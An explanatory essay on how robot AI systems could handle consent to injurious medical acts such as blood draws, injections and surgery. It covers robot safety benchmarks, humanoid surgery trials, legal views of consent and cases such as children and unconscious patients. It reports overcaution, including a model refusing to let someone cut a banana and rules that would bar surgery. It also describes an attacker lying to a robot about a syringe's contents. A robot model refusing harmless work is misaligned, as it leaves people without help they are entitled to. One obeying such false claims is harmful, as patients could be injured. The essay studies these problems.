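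One of the generated rules requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions". This is too broad, since it applies even to wiping a table, and too vague for a robot holding a needle, since it doesn't specify whose consent counts or what that person needs to know. The same list also requires the robot to avoid actions that could cause harm or distress, with no exception for people who agree to them, so the robot may not injure someone even with their consent.

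In a live demonstration, a model judged from a video call whether to use a knife on whatever lay on a cutting board. When it was a hand, the model correctly rejected the cut under its rule against harming living things, but that rule would also forbid hand surgery. In another trial, the model refused to let someone cut a banana on the grounds that bananas are fragile.

A newer version, ASIMOV-2.0, is a better test of whether models understand danger. Jindal and colleagues wrote 319 text scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images with questions about physical limits, such as which objects are too heavy for a given robot. For each text scenario, a model has to name the most likely injury and decide whether a proposed action eliminates the risk, reduces it, increases it or makes no difference. The leading models of September 2025 named the injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average, but the best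 score for judging the action was only 74%. Current models would probably do better.

A higher score wouldn't be much evidence about needles, though, because a vaccination makes a puncture certain and a serious illness less likely, so "increases" and "reduces" are both partly right. The questions also don't cover whether the person agreed. *EmbodiSafety*, a benchmark from November 2026, continues this work on how well AI systems recognize and respond to physical risks.

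The ASIMOV method could produce the missing questions. Sermanet and colleagues made their injury questions harder by having a model add a fact that reverses the right answer. A question could describe a robot about to draw blood from a patient who has agreed to it, and then add that the patient has just said no. A model that gave the same answer with and without the refusal would get one of the two wrong.

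Even a robot that passed might not be able to act on its answer. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered approach to safety, in which a model reasons about what is safe and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. If the model approved an injection, a collision system without that information might still keep the needle away from the arm. Engineers would have to let the model override the collision system, which would be risky, or give that system a precise description of the permitted puncture.

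### A humanoid with surgical instruments

Humanoid robots removed gallbladders from two pigs in a study published in July 2026, which makes these gaps harder to ignore. A surgeon steered the robots throughout, so they didn't need rules about what to cut. But according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), the team adapted humanoids that anyone can buy, rather than surgical robots, and they worked with standard surgical instruments.

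UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two operations using humanoid robots that are 5 feet tall and weigh 60 pounds, compared with about 1,800 pounds for a specialized surgical system. In one operation, a robot worked with a human assistant, and in the other, two robots worked together. The robots needed recalibrating several times, which made the operations much slower than with existing surgical robots. Use on patients is still years away.

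The university's engineers also suggest that the same robot could fetch tools and clean the operating room, and one of their goals is to build an autonomous surgical assistant. Its purpose would then no longer limit what it may cut. A humanoid that can hold a scalpel can also carry it out of the room, whereas Aletta has only a blood-drawing needle and a place for the patient's arm, so it can't remove a gallbladder however badly its software fails.

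AutoRT's ban on sharp objects would make a general-purpose robot useless in surgery, but removing the ban would let it pick up a knife anywhere. Sermanet and colleagues recommend adapting the rules to each workplace, so that a hospital's robots would follow different rules from a factory's. That helps, but this robot's job would also change within the same room. It should be allowed to cut tissue during an operation but not while mopping the floor afterward, so someone has to decide when the permission begins and ends.

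The hardware might help a little, because the robots couldn't hold surgical tools until the engineers built adapters. If a hospital locked the adapters away and a surgeon attached them for each operation, the robot couldn't start an operation by itself. It could still pick up a kitchen knife, so it would still need a rule about knives.

These robots may also have less supervision in the places where they are most useful. Shanglei Liu, one of the surgeons, told ABC News in *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) that the robots could work on a ship or in a village. A surgeon could operate the robot remotely, but there might be nobody in the room to notice that the patient had changed their mind.

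### What a robot would have to know about consent

Work on consent in human-robot interaction takes a different approach from Google DeepMind's lists. In *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) argue that consent can justify a robot in doing something that would normally violate a norm, and can lead the people around it to accept this. On that view, injuring people stays banned except for particular acts they consent to. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, similarly draws on the legal maxim *volenti*, roughly that a person who willingly accepts something isn't wronged by it. The maxim has limits, since the customers' consent to body modification in *R v BM* was not a defence.

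A robot that relied on consent would need to know a lot. *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction* (Lintvedt, 2022) quotes legal scholar Roger Brownsword's list of what an account of consent must cover. The table applies this list to a blood draw.

| What has to be settled | In a blood draw | Where a robot could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Can the patient understand and decide? | Mostly from staff, though a conversation may reveal confusion |
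| Free and informed choice | Has someone explained the test, without pressure? | A record of the explanation, and the patient's own answers |
| Scope | Which arm, what test and how many attempts? | The doctor's order and what the patient agreed to |
| Signal | Has the patient agreed, and do they still agree? | Speech, posture and movement |

Cameras and microphones help mainly with the last row. The other rows depend on what is in the patient's mind or on what happened before the robot arrived, so a robot can't determine whether consent is valid through better perception alone.

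A patient's signal of consent is also harder for a general-purpose robot to interpret. An arm held out to Aletta can mean little except agreement to a blood draw, but the same gesture to a humanoid might be a request for a blood test, a glass of water or help getting out of bed. The humanoid would have to ask, and a spoken question such as "May I take blood from this arm now?" would also establish part of what the patient is consenting to.

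Some patients may find it hard to refuse when a polite humanoid robot asks to insert a needle, because people often respond to humanlike machines as they would to people. A robot could also take a vague murmur as consent. It would be safer to require a clear yes, and to have a person ask whenever the answer is unclear.

### Trying to write the exception

Suppose engineers added an exception to a robot's rules, allowing it to injure a person if the injury is part of medical treatment and the person agrees. This exception would cause problems in four cases.

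Suppose a visitor tells a hospital robot that a syringe contains vitamins and that the patient has agreed to the injection, when it actually contains a dangerous dose of insulin. Sermanet and colleagues discuss a similar trick, in which a robot is asked to deliver a cake that is really a bomb, and concede that no constitution can help unless the robot has information it can trust. Their rules did work when the danger was visible. In a small set of driving examples, a separate model with the best rules caught every bad command, which it could check against pictures of the road.

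A robot can't confirm with a camera that a prescription is genuine, the way it can detect a pedestrian. It would need to check the drug, the patient and the order against hospital records, without relying on anything the person requesting the injection told it. If it can't check them, it should refuse. That will sometimes delay a real nurse, but the nurse can give the injection by hand.

A patient who pulls an arm away might be refusing, moving by reflex or reacting to cold alcohol. A fixed-purpose robot such as Aletta can simply end the draw when the arm moves too much. A general-purpose robot could stop and ask what the patient wants, which is closer to what a person should do under English guidance.

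The robot would often have to stop and ask whether the patient still consents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one patient in 100 withdraws consent, and that the robot recognizes 95% of withdrawals but also mistakes the movements of 5% of the other patients for withdrawal. Among 1,000 patients, it would stop for nine or ten real withdrawals and about 50 false alarms, so roughly five stops in six would be unnecessary. Before the puncture, a false alarm wastes only a few seconds, while a missed refusal means puncturing someone who has said no. Engineers should therefore make the robot more sensitive, even if this causes more false alarms. Once the needle is in, the robot has to remove it safely before asking.

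**The patient is a child.** In England a parent can usually consent for a young child, and a child under 16 who understands the treatment well enough can consent alone. The robot can't tell from a camera image whether the adult in the room is the child's parent, or how much the child understands. The rule about stopping when a patient withdraws their arm also fails, because most toddlers pull away from a needle, and a nurse may reasonably go ahead with a vaccination while the parent holds the child still. A robot that stopped for every movement couldn't vaccinate most toddlers, but one that ignored the movements of anyone small would be frightening and would eventually ignore a small adult. It seems much better to leave children to people, as the FDA's authorization of Aletta does, than to try to write this exception now.

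A rule requiring explicit consent would stop a robot from helping an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death, while a rule requiring only that the patient hasn't objected would let it do anything to someone who is asleep. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient in an emergency when waiting would be dangerous, unless they know that the patient has validly refused that treatment in advance. To follow the same rule, a robot would have to judge whether the emergency is real and whether the treatment can wait until the patient wakes up, and check whether a refusal is on file.

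A patient under anaesthetic needs a different rule, because the patient has consented only to a particular operation. If a humanoid removing a gallbladder notices a suspicious mole, cutting it out might be good medicine, but the patient has not agreed to it. The robot should leave the mole alone and tell the surgeon, who can ask the patient later.
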